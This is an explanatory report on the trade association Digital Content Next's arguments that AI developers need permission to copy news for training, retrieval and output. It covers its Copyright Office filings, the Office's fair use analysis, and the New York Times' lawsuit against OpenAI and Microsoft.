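# Digital Content Next on copyright and AI training: its filings, arguments and proposals

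## What is Digital Content Next, and what is in dispute?

Digital Content Next (DCN) is a US trade association of companies that publish news and entertainment online. DCN says it began in June 2001 as the Online Publishers Association. It lobbies on issues such as online privacy and digital advertising. Since 2023 it has also argued that AI developers need permission, and should pay, when they copy its members' work to build and run systems such as ChatGPT. Developers reply that much of this copying is fair use, the defence in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying.

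### The association and its interest

Digital Content Next's *Current Members* had 48 entries on 1 September 2026. They include The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Dow Jones and NPR, but also Major League Baseball, WebMD and America's Test Kitchen. The number of separate companies is smaller, since Fox, Hearst and NBCUniversal each have three entries.

Jason Kint, the chief executive, is DCN's main public voice. He previously ran digital media businesses for about twenty years, including the CBS Sports website. Chris Pedigo, who joined in 2011, handles government affairs. He represents the association before Congress, the White House, federal agencies and state legislatures, according to Digital Content Next's staff profile, *Chris Pedigo*. Older accounts of the membership may be out of date. Kint (2023), in *Competition in the Digital Advertising Ecosystem*,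 told a Senate subcommittee that DCN had more than 60 media companies, including Disney, which is not on the 2026 list.

DCN has a direct commercial interest in the dispute. Digital Content Next's *Membership Overview* requires members to sell their content through advertising, subscriptions or sponsorship, employ people to bring in revenue and pay annual dues. Non-profits such as NPR can join on the same terms. The same page describes DCN's policy work as serving "the business interests of digital content companies". Most of the people on Digital Content Next's *Board of Directors* come from the commercial side of their companies, including the Associated Press's chief revenue officer and The Washington Post's head of monetization. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over this question, also has an executive on the board.

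If developers need permission to train on their work, DCN's members can sell it. Otherwise, members can still charge for access to paywalled archives or live feeds, but they lose most of their bargaining power over anything a crawler can already reach. DCN's statements are therefore advocacy, as OpenAI's are, though that doesn't make its legal argument wrong.

DCN is easy to confuse with the News/Media Alliance, a far larger association that is on the same side on AI and copyright. The News/Media Alliance (2025) said in a court brief that it had over 2,200 US publishers as members, from the biggest newspaper and magazine groups to hyperlocal papers. DCN has a few dozen members, mostly large brands. They include broadcasters and sports and health sites as well as newspapers.

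### One article, four kinds of copying

Suppose a DCN member publishes a long investigation into a city's water supply on an open web page funded by advertising. An AI company might copy it at four points.

An AI company first collects the page, either by sending out a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads them, or by taking it from an existing archive. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the Times case, describes a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's index of billions of web pages, along with datasets that OpenAI assembled itself. Scripts then extract the prose from the page's code and may lose the byline. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), usually called the Part 3 report, treats this as the clearest case of copying, because developers make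 a new copy each time they download works, move them between storage systems or convert them to new formats. Most of those who wrote to the Office agreed or did not contest this.

The developer then trains the model on large amounts of text, copying the dataset to fast storage and feeding it through the model in batches. Software measures how far the model's predictions are from the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the predictions closer. Developers and publishers disagree about how much of any one article survives in those numbers. The Copyright Office reasons that if a model can produce a passage from the water investigation word for word without being given it in the prompt, the passage must exist in some form inside the model. In that case, anyone who copies the model may also be copying part of the article.

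A trained model has no information about events after its training data ends, so developers add retrieval (also called RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation), which fetches current pages when a user asks a question. OpenAI introduced this in early 2023. If someone asks ChatGPT about the city's water, the system turns the question into a search query, receives links and short snippets, and may then request the article itself and pick out relevant excerpts. Other systems search a database of pages that the developer copied beforehand. Both methods copy text, though sometimes only a little. OpenAI says that in over 96% of the retrieval instances its opponents complain of, it received only snippets from Microsoft's Bing search engine and never requested the page.

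Finally, the output, which is the answer on the user's screen, might repeat the newspaper's sentences, paraphrase them closely, or give only the facts. The difference matters because copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts. Anyone may report the lead level in the water once the newspaper has published it. But the U.S. Copyright Office's view is that near-exact copies of the text probably infringe. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim repetition in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a count that would not include close paraphrase.

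DCN objects to all four. *DCN's Principles for Development and Governance of Generative AI* (June 2023) says that developers should not crawl publishers' content, or use it for "training, surfacing or synthesizing", without express authorization. Crawling is collection, and surfacing and synthesizing correspond roughly to retrieval and output, though DCN did not define either word. DCN asked for negotiated payment, not a ban. It also qualified its legal claim, writing that "most" of this use would "likely" go far beyond fair use, which leaves room for some that does not.

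### The fair use test

A publisher that sues has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. If it succeeds, the developer can plead fair use but has to prove it, so the publisher benefits if the evidence on a fair use point is evenly balanced. Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, relies heavily on this rule, arguing that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove that they did no harm to the publishers' market. In its motion, OpenAI faults the publishers for producing no traffic analysis of their own.

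Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors. Judges weigh them together, and they may consider other things as well.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, weighs towards fair use. OpenAI argues that the newspaper wrote its water investigation to engage readers, whereas training extracts general patterns of language and facts about the world from an enormous amount of text. This argument is fairly strong for training but weaker for retrieval, because a resident who asks ChatGPT what is wrong with the water wants much the same thing as one who opens the newspaper's website. OpenAI responds that its browsing service is a research tool that extracts facts and links to its sources. OpenAI's commercial motive counts against it, but less so the more transformative the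 use is.

The next factor is the nature of the copied work. Courts allow more copying from published, factual works than from unpublished or imaginative ones, so this factor tends to favour the developer. How strongly it does so depends on the article. An investigation contains much more of its writer's own expression than sports results from 1941 or a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, which are among OpenAI's examples of works with little or no protection.

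The third factor is how much the defendant took. The developer copied the whole article, which seems to count against it, but courts also consider whether the purpose required that much copying and how much of the text reached the public. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers New York allowed Google to scan entire books, partly because people searching them saw only snippets. So copying the whole water investigation for training does not necessarily defeat the defence, as long as ChatGPT does not show users much of the text.

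The last factor is the effect on the market for the work or on its value. The main concern is market substitution, where the copier's product replaces the original. If residents read ChatGPT's answer and never open the article, the newspaper loses the advertising income their visits would have brought. OpenAI replies that this loss does not count when the reader only wanted the facts, since nobody owns facts, and it again relies on the Google decision. Publishers also point to market dilution, the harm from large numbers of AI-made articles that compete with theirs without copying them. Whether the law recognises that harm is one of the main open questions.

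Courts can give some fair use factors more weight than others. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a federal court found that two factors favoured each side but still ruled against the AI company, Ross Intelligence, according to *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block. Ross had copied Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to build a competing legal research tool. The court gave more weight to purpose and market effect, which both favoured Thomson Reuters. DCN and the developers also argue mostly about these two factors.

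### What *Warhol* decided

The leading recent case on the purpose of a use is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Andy Warhol had made a screenprint from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Decades later, the Foundation licensed the print, *Orange Prince*, to a magazine without Goldsmith's permission. The Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith.

The ruling concerned only the first fair use factor. Warhol had plainly added something to the photograph, but the Court held that new expression or a new message is not enough by itself. The Foundation had licensed the picture commercially to illustrate a magazine about Prince, and the Court found that this use had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph. The Foundation therefore needed a good reason for using this particular photograph, as a parodist has for quoting the song being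 mocked, and it did not offer one. The Court did not hold that Warhol broke the law by making the print. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that showing it in a non-profit museum might well point towards fair use.

Publishers read the ruling to mean that copying in order to compete with the original is not fair use. The News/Media Alliance calls that the ruling's core principle. Kint goes further and says the Court based its decision on harm to the photograph's market. That is too strong, because the Court was not deciding the fourth fair use factor, market effect. It did, however, treat the risk of substitution as relevant to whether a use is justified.

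Developers and their allies rely on a different part of the opinion, where the Court said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in support of OpenAI's position, argues that training is therefore a distinct use. It argues that training cannot replace anything because it shows nothing to the public, and that ChatGPT's later answers about the city's water are a separate question. Kint also wants each phase judged separately, but expects the developers to fail at each one.

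The main disagreement is over how far courts should separate different uses. The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that different uses need separate consideration, but adds that compiling a dataset or training a model is rarely anyone's ultimate purpose, and that courts must also look at the use as a whole. If an AI answer replaces the water investigation, that could count only against the answer under the Justice Department's approach, but against the training as well under the Office's. *Warhol* does not clearly settle this, since it concerned a single picture that the public could see, not copies made inside a machine. It seems to help publishers most with retrieval and output, where the AI product and the newspaper may serve the same reader for the same reason.

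### Who decides

Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair. The Times's suit is before Judge Sidney Stein, a federal trial judge in New York. In September 2026, both sides asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no important facts are in dispute. Other trial judges would not have to follow his ruling. A decision by the appeals court above him would bind the trial courts in its region, and a Supreme Court decision would bind all trial courts.

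Congress can change the rules, for instance by rewriting section 107 or setting up a licensing system. The Department of Justice says that any wholesale rewriting of copyright principles for AI should be left to elected representatives. Its statement is an argument to the court and is not binding. The federal government has not always taken the developers' side of these arguments. In *Warhol*, it filed a brief supporting Goldsmith.

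By law, the Copyright Office conducts studies and advises Congress. In August 2023 it published a Notice of Inquiry, a request for public comments, on AI and copyright. It received more than 10,000 comments, including DCN's, and drew on them in its Part 3 report of May 2025, where it declined to give an opinion on specific cases. The Justice Department argues that the report's view of market harm deserves no deference. It cites *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading. Judges and Congress can still adopt the Office's reasoning if they find it persuasive.

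## What did it ask the Copyright Office, and what did the Office answer?

Digital Content Next (DCN) set out its view of fair use in its June 2023 principles for generative AI, almost three months before the Copyright Office asked for comments. DCN accepts that copying for AI needs a fair use analysis like any other copying. It says most such use, in both training and output, would probably fail that analysis, but it cites no cases and doesn't discuss the four fair use factors.

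The same clause covers exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of text. DCN wants any such exception to be narrow, so that it doesn't damage publishers or open "pathways for uses that would otherwise require permission". The US has no copyright exception specifically for text and data mining, and developers there rely on fair use. DCN seems to have been guarding against Congress adopting one from abroad.

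The U.S. Copyright Office later surveyed foreign exceptions and found that they vary widely. British law allows mining only for non-commercial research. Japan allows copying for data analysis as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work's expression, but its 2024 guidance excludes copying a database whose owner already sells licences for that kind of analysis. The European Union has one exception for research and cultural heritage institutions, and a broader one that lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. DCN did not say which of these it could accept. It would probably accept the British rule, but probably not the broader European one, because that rule allows mining unless publishers object and DCN wants developers to get express authorization first.

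### The October 2023 filing

The U.S. Copyright Office published *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, a Notice of Inquiry, on 30 August 2023. It contained 34 questions for the public, according to Creative Commons' *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry*. DCN filed its comments in docket COLC-2023-0006 on 30 October, the day the first comment round closed.

Pedigo (2023) summarised the filing for DCN in *DCN submits comments on Artificial Intelligence*. DCN argued that there is no blanket fair use exemption for generative AI systems. It asked the Office to make clear that training "is not per se a fair use" and to explain how each fair use factor would apply to different training scenarios.

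"Per se" here means automatically, whatever the facts, so denying that training is fair use per se means only that it is not always fair use. Someone could agree with that and still think nine in ten training runs are lawful. DCN's June principles made a stronger claim, that most of this use would probably fail the fair use test. DCN did not assert in either document that training is never fair use.

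The October request was therefore modest, and the Office could grant it without taking a view on any pending case. It was also close to existing law, since the Supreme Court had already held that fair use calls for case-by-case analysis rather than bright-line rules. But the request did respond to a view that some first-round commenters held. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright (Reply Comments)* (2023), they had argued that past cases support a categorical fair use exception for training.

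Some DCN members went further than the association. The Associated Press told the Office that training adds nothing new to the original works and merely uses them to make replacements for them. The New York Times argued that using its articles to power tools that produce close summaries of them is not transformative.

DCN wanted guidance because more than ten lawsuits were already pending. Pedigo hoped that a statement from the Office would help courts resolve them quickly, give copyright holders more certainty and speed up the market for licences. Advice that most training needs no permission would also have provided certainty, but it would have weakened that market. The Office later noted that the unsettled law was affecting licensing. Some developers may have bought licences to avoid the uncertainty, while others may have held back because they were counting on fair use.

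### Comments on the other side

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2023) represents technology companies and describes its members as leaders in AI innovation. It considers training highly transformative and compared an AI system to a reader, who does not have to pay for what they learn from a book. It also argued that much training material has no identifiable author, and that developers who had to buy licences would deal mainly with the largest and most litigious copyright holders, making their datasets less diverse.

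Authors Alliance (2023), whose comment drew on authors' accounts of using generative AI in their own work, similarly argued that training is fair use "in the vast majority of cases". It said that the copying is an intermediate step towards content that does not infringe, and that broader data makes models better and less biased. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, also considers training highly transformative.

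These positions are further from DCN's June principles than from its October request. "The vast majority of cases" allows for exceptions, so Authors Alliance could have accepted that training is not fair use per se, but not DCN's view of the typical case. Most publishers' groups also allowed for exceptions. The Association of American Publishers, for example, said that training might be fair in "very limited circumstances". Nearly everyone agreed that the facts matter, but they disagreed about whether the facts usually favor fair use and who should bear the cost if permission is needed.

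The venture capital firm a16z warned that copyright liability would kill or badly hamper AI development and cause the US to lose its lead. CCIA, a16z and others also argued that a licensing requirement would hurt competition by entrenching the richest developers. The U.S. Copyright Office took this concern seriously but did not think it changed the fair use analysis. It reasoned that licensing is always easier for companies with more money, and that antitrust law is the better tool for dealing with market power.

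### How the Office judged the purpose of training

The U.S. Copyright Office answered in its Part 3 report, published in May 2025. The Office made the statement DCN had asked for, though not in DCN's words. It expects the fair use defence to succeed for some training and fail for the rest. It also went through all four fair use factors, as DCN had also asked.

On the first factor, purpose, the Office concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative". One of its examples was Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep*, which people read for pleasure, whereas a model trained on copies of it in several languages might translate emails or correct grammar. The Office found it hard to compare the two uses without seeing a transformation. This is hard to reconcile with DCN's prediction that most use for training would go far beyond fair use,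 although a transformative use can still fail the overall test.

The Office treats transformation as a matter of degree that depends largely on how the developer deploys the model. Training is most transformative when the model is for research, or for a closed system that performs a task such as content moderation. It is hardly transformative when a developer further trains an image model on a popular animated series and uses it to generate that series' characters. Many uses fall in between. Training a model on sound recordings to make new recordings is "at best, modestly transformative", because the new recordings serve the same audience, but using the same model to remove distortion could be more transformative. If a chatbot reliably refuses to reproduce articles, it is less able to substitute for them, and the training behind it may be more transformative.

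The Office was more favourable to publishers on retrieval. Using news articles as its example, it said that a system that fetches an article relevant to a user's question, then summarises or abridges it, is less likely to be making a transformative use than one that offers a link. It cited earlier cases such as *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), in which a federal trial court found that republishing text from news stories without adding commentary or insight was not transformative.

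The Office also rejected the argument, made by developers such as Google and Anthropic, that training is "non-expressive" because it analyses statistical patterns and does not use the work as a piece of writing. The Office replied that language models train on very long passages and absorb how authors choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which is the essence of expression in writing.

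The other defence was CCIA's comparison with a human reader. The Office replied that a student cannot copy every book in the library and call it fair use because they want to learn. It added that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and ends up with a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. I find the first reply stronger because, although CCIA's reader pays nothing for learning from the book, somebody normally bought or licensed the copy.

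Two smaller points under the first factor matter to DCN's members. Whether a use is commercial depends on the use, not the organisation's legal status, so a developer's use may still be commercial if its data came from a non-profit. Knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should count against fair use, though it does not settle the question. Commenters had reported that training datasets contained paywalled articles. This second point helps a newspaper with a paywall more than one that publishes openly online.

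### The kind of work and the amount copied

The second factor is probably the weakest for news publishers. The Office said it will count against fair use where the works are highly expressive or unpublished, but DCN's members mostly sell published work, and much of it is factual. In a footnote, the Office cites the Supreme Court's remark that copying a news broadcast may have a stronger claim to fair use than copying a film. Several commenters observed, however, that this factor rarely affects the result much.

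The Office's analysis of the amount copied initially favored the publishers, because developers usually copy whole works and that ordinarily weighs against them. The Office also thought this copying was harder to justify than Google's scanning of entire books, because Google needed the full text to make it searchable, while a general-purpose model does not need any particular article.

But the Office accepted that developers may need huge quantities of complete works to match the performance of current models. Copying on that scale could be reasonable if the purpose is transformative, especially if little of the text reaches the public. In that case, the third factor may not count against the developer at all. Much therefore depends on whether safeguards keep the models from reproducing the text, and the evidence before the Office conflicted. Meta said in one lawsuit that nobody could get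 its Llama model to produce more than 1% of any work. In another, music publishers said Anthropic's models had produced identical or nearly identical copies of their works.

### Market harm and the dilution theory

The Office gave publishers most support on the fourth factor, the effect on the market. It recognised lost sales as a harm where a model can readily produce copies, or near copies, of the works it trained on. The National Association of Broadcasters had described an AI system reproducing a local station's news stories almost word for word. The Office also found that retrieval can replace the original, since a user satisfied with the answer will not pay for the article. It treated lost licence fees as a further possible harm where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop.

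The Office's most contested idea is market dilution. Suppose thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale. None of them copies an existing book, but readers buy fewer novels by human authors and have more trouble finding them. The Office would count this as harm to the market for the novels the model trained on. It relied on the statute, which refers to the "effect" of the use on the potential market without limiting it to sales lost to copies. It argued that the speed and scale of AI output make the risk serious. It would also count some harm from imitations of an author's style, even though copyright does not protect style as a separate element.

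Meta, Google and Authors Alliance had argued against this approach before the Office adopted it. Meta cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 appeals court decision about video games, for the principle that entering the market for works of the same type does not by itself count against a copier's fair use claim. Authors Alliance said it could think of no fair use case in which a court had taken such a broad view of market harm. The AI company Scenario warned that the approach could amount to a ban on the technology.

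The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged that its dilution theory was "uncharted territory". Citing the Google Books ruling, it accepts that the harm has to involve something copyright protects, but dilution by definition includes competition from works that take no protected expression. The Office answers that the copying happened earlier, during training, and made the competing works possible. That is a reasonable reading of a broadly worded statute, but it goes further than the existing cases.

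It is also less clear how dilution would work for news. The Office's main examples were novels and music, where works can compete for people's time or for a share of the same royalties. A newspaper that breaks a story loses readers mainly to other accounts of the same facts, which anyone may write. DCN's members have a more straightforward claim when an AI product closely summarises their article.

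The Office quoted DCN, which it misnamed "Digital Context Next", in its discussion of public benefits. DCN had argued that AI systems appropriate the value of news articles and may make it impossible for publishers to keep producing them, which is "surely not in the public interest". Developers had pointed to benefits in medicine, education and creative work. The Office saw strong claims on both sides and could not conclude that unlicensed training brought copyright-related benefits that would change the fair use balance. It did not treat DCN's warning as a separate reason to reject fair use, or the developers' promised benefits as a reason to accept it.

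### The overall balance

The Office expects purpose and market effect to carry considerable weight. It considers non-commercial research that does not let users reproduce the works likely to be fair use. It considers copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted, competing content unlikely to be fair, at least when the developer could reasonably have bought a licence. Many uses fall between these two, probably including an AI company's training of a general chatbot on openly available news articles.

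DCN could therefore claim success on its October request but not on its June forecast. The Office came closest to that forecast when it concluded that a developer exceeds the accepted limits of fair use if it exploits "vast troves" of protected work commercially and its system's output then competes with the originals in markets that already exist, especially if the developer gained access illegally. It did not say that most training fits this description.

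Other publishers had a similarly mixed reaction. The News/Media Alliance welcomed the findings on market harm and licensing. But in comments quoted in MediaPost's *The AI Copyright Dodge*, it complained that the Office had declined to make definitive statements on transformative use. It argued that most AI models do not consistently have adequate safeguards against competing uses, and wanted a broader conclusion that would push developers to add them.

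### The report's status

The Office released Part 3 as a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025, citing inquiries from Congress and interest from others. It promised a final version soon and expected no substantive changes to the analysis or conclusions. The next day, the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. Perlmutter sued, and in September 2025 a divided federal appeals court allowed her to keep working while the case continued. The copy on the Office's website is still labeled pre-publication.

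The report never bound the courts, so neither the label nor the dismissal changes its formal legal force. But both give its opponents, who now include the Justice Department, an easy way to question its authority.

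## Why does it side with The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft?

The Copyright Office left it to the courts to decide whether any particular developer's training is fair use. The New York Times, a DCN member, brought the best-known news case on that question when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. DCN had been saying for six months that most such copying would probably fail the fair use test, so it could support the suit without changing its position. Supporting the suit also serves its members' commercial interests.

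### The case so far

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it had been in good-faith talks with the newspaper and learned of the suit by reading about it in the Times. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the claims of direct infringement, contributory infringement (helping others to infringe) and trademark violations proceed, but dismissed others, including those for unfair competition, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). That same month, a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to his court, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

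The Times now has four groups of co-plaintiffs: the publishers of the New York Daily News and several other papers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. The plaintiffs together claim more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. About 6 million are Times articles, the oldest from 1928. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in its training data.

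Both sides asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. The publishers want Stein to reject the fair use defence and to rule that statutory damages run per article, not per newspaper issue, which would multiply the damages. In October they withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that the publishers' lawyers had paid for it without saying so. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, but by late November he had not ruled on fair use. In September, Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* said a trial could take place in 2027.

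### Substitution

Kint published his article on the motions four days after the parties filed them. His main argument is about substitution. He writes that if courts allow this copying, publishers will be subsidising their own replacement. He borrows the phrase "copyright's bête noire" from the publishers' brief, which takes it from *Warhol*. He overstates what *Warhol* decided about market harm.

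OpenAI replies that only competition with an article's wording counts. It cites Stein's own April 2025 opinion, in which he wrote that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. It also argues that most of the Times articles are too old to compete with anything. More than 95% appeared before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an event in 1975 is unlikely to cancel a subscription to today's paper. This argument is good on current readership, but it doesn't address sales of access to the archive and has little bearing on retrieval of new articles.

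The test results favour OpenAI on whether its models repeat the articles' wording. Its expert asked about 710 of the articles and found no verbatim repetition in more than 68,000 answers. He then tried to force the models to repeat 19 articles, and got 2.3% of the text on average. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and included some models that the public cannot use. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. In the Google Books case, the plaintiffs' experts had recovered 16% of a book, and Google still won. All these figures come from OpenAI's brief, which argues its side of the case, and they would not include close paraphrase.

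The publishers have better evidence on readers' habits. Filings unsealed on 17 September contain internal messages and testimony in which executives at OpenAI and Microsoft describe chatbots as substitutes for visiting the source. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, who wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period". Microsoft's records also showed that users clicked through to the Times and the Daily News far less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine.

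That seems to conflict with Microsoft's claim in its motion that there is "no evidence of market substitution" (quoted in MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims*, 2026). But an executive who calls a chatbot a substitute probably means that people use it instead of a news site. On OpenAI's reading of the law, that is harmless unless they also get the publisher's protected wording. The click figures concern Copilot's live answers, so they support the publishers' case on retrieval much more than on training.

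### A separate justification for each copy

Kint also argues that no single defence can cover everything the companies did. The publishers, he writes, want a ruling on the copying at each phase rather than attacking the existence of AI as one illegal act. Their brief lists five phases: acquisition, training, grounding (their word for retrieval), outputs, and a fifth redacted in the public version, which Kint believes involves copies passing between OpenAI and Microsoft. For now, the publishers are pressing the grounding and output claims only against Microsoft, because a request for sanctions against OpenAI is still pending.

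The publishers say OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007 under a licence that allowed only non-commercial language education, research and technology development. If that is right, OpenAI may have a legal problem with that collection even if training is fair use in general, which is why the publishers want acquisition considered separately from the other phases.

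OpenAI also separates training from retrieval, and argues that both are fair use. Its fallback argument for retrieval is that the publishers gave permission by not opting out. In March 2023 it announced that websites could block its browsing agent by adding two lines to robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper waited nearly a year to block the agent. OpenAI cites *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a trial court treated a site owner's failure to opt out of search indexing as consent. The publishers deny that any such licence exists, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Even if OpenAI's argument succeeds, it covers only copies made before each publisher blocked the agent. It also contradicts DCN's rule that a publisher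 who says nothing has not given permission.

Kint does not address the possibility that his strongest evidence of substitution, which concerns answers, may not count against training if Stein separates uses as strictly as the Justice Department wants. The publishers therefore need the court to treat the phases separately when it considers acquisition, but together when it considers the market effect of training. Strict separation could lead to the view the Wikimedia Foundation took in a filing that supported neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation told the court training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

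### OpenAI's taste for curated pages

Kint also points to WebText, a dataset that OpenAI built for GPT-2, an early model, and later expanded for GPT-3. The publishers say that OpenAI prioritized pages that people had already filtered for quality. For Kint, this undermines the idea that the web is one undifferentiated mass of text, because OpenAI's engineers wanted good writing, which professional publishers pay to produce.

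OpenAI answers that it collected many kinds of text to build general-purpose models and did not target news. It adds that copyright does not reward labour, however valuable the result. In the unsealed messages, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called its models "excellent at news", which slightly weakens the first claim. But the messages do not show that OpenAI sought out news in particular, and pages that people pick out as worth reading are not necessarily written by professionals.

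The second part is harder for Kint to answer. A developer might value an article for its facts or for its writing, and copyright protects only the writing. Evidence that OpenAI preferred good pages does not show which of the two it valued. The evidence does support the narrower point that the articles were worth something to the companies that copied them, which matters more to the argument over licensing.

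### Traffic growth

In its motion, OpenAI points out that the Times has more revenue and more subscribers than ever, having passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. Kint says this proves nothing, because a publisher can grow and still lose readers it would otherwise have had. He adds that company-wide growth cannot justify the use of any individual work.

Kint is right about the logic, but he doesn't mention that OpenAI has more than traffic totals. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, tried to answer directly the question Kint says OpenAI ignored. He used data on individual people to see whether they visited the publishers' sites less after they started using ChatGPT, and found no effect. However, he lacked enough user data for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked only at overall traffic for those two. A study of visits also cannot detect lost licence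 fees.

The publishers' main response, like Kint's, is that the burden of proof lies with OpenAI and Microsoft.

### National security and the Justice Department

Finally, Kint objects to the claim that America must win the AI race. He accuses the companies and their allies of disguising industry lobbying as national security policy, and says copyright law makes no exception on those grounds. His criticism applies more to the government than to OpenAI, whose own brief concentrates on purpose, facts and the absence of harm.

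The Department of Justice filed its statement of interest on 1 September 2026. The federal government can do this in any pending case without the court's permission. The Department first makes a security argument that AI helps to analyse intelligence and improve weapons, and that rules slowing American developers would help foreign rivals who don't face them. It then argues that requiring licences for training would harm competition, because perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and that the fees would go mostly to "old mainstream media companies".

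Most of the Department's legal argument does not depend on any of this. It relies heavily on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy existing computer code verbatim so that programmers could use familiar skills on a new smartphone platform. The Department argues that copying articles to teach a model is at least as transformative. To counter the market dilution argument, it cites the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. If later competition made that copying unlawful, the Department says, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for every book. The Copyright Office objected to CCIA's comparison with a human reader because of the difference in scale, and that objection applies here too.

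Kint is probably right that national security shouldn't count here. Under *Google v. Oracle*, a court may weigh the public benefits of copying as part of the fourth factor, but the Supreme Court also asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with creative expression. Better writing tools would easily qualify, while intelligence analysis seems a poor fit. Stein could agree with Kint on this and still accept everything the Department says about transformation.

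The filing divided people who might have been expected to agree. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it had surprised key agencies. Kint quotes Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the Trump legal movement, who called on the Department to withdraw the filing. Davis said that it would let "Big Tech oligarchs" copy and sell every creative work in America without permission or payment, and called the security argument "un-American and absurd". His objection is about property rights and adds little to the fair use analysis. It is useful to DCN mainly because it shows that the publishers have allies on the right.

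*DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), by the law professor Sag, broadly agrees with the Justice Department and calls its filing a huge victory for OpenAI, but notes that Judge Stein is free to ignore it. Sag is not neutral either, having filed one of the briefs OpenAI now quotes. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that the publishers have asked Stein to give the statement no weight because, they say, it overlooked both the evidence and the Copyright Office.

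### What earlier AI rulings mean for news

Three trial judges ruled on AI training and fair use in 2025. The most useful ruling for DCN's side is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, but Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then commissioned about 25,000 memos of legal questions and answers, which a contractor wrote using Westlaw's headnotes, according to Jenner & Block. Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes and rejected its fair use defence.

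The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Kint's article. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that it was the first American appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

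Rightsholders hope to extend the ruling against Ross to chatbots. Madigan (2026) makes that case for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The ruling is most useful to publishers because Ross lost even though its customers never saw the headnotes. The tool only pointed them to existing judicial opinions. This complicates the Justice Department's argument that training shows nothing to the public.

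But Ross's tool had only one job, the same as Westlaw's, while ChatGPT also writes code and plans holidays. The ruling therefore applies best to products that answer questions about the news, and less well to the training of a general model. It does not bind Stein, whose court is in a different region. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use.

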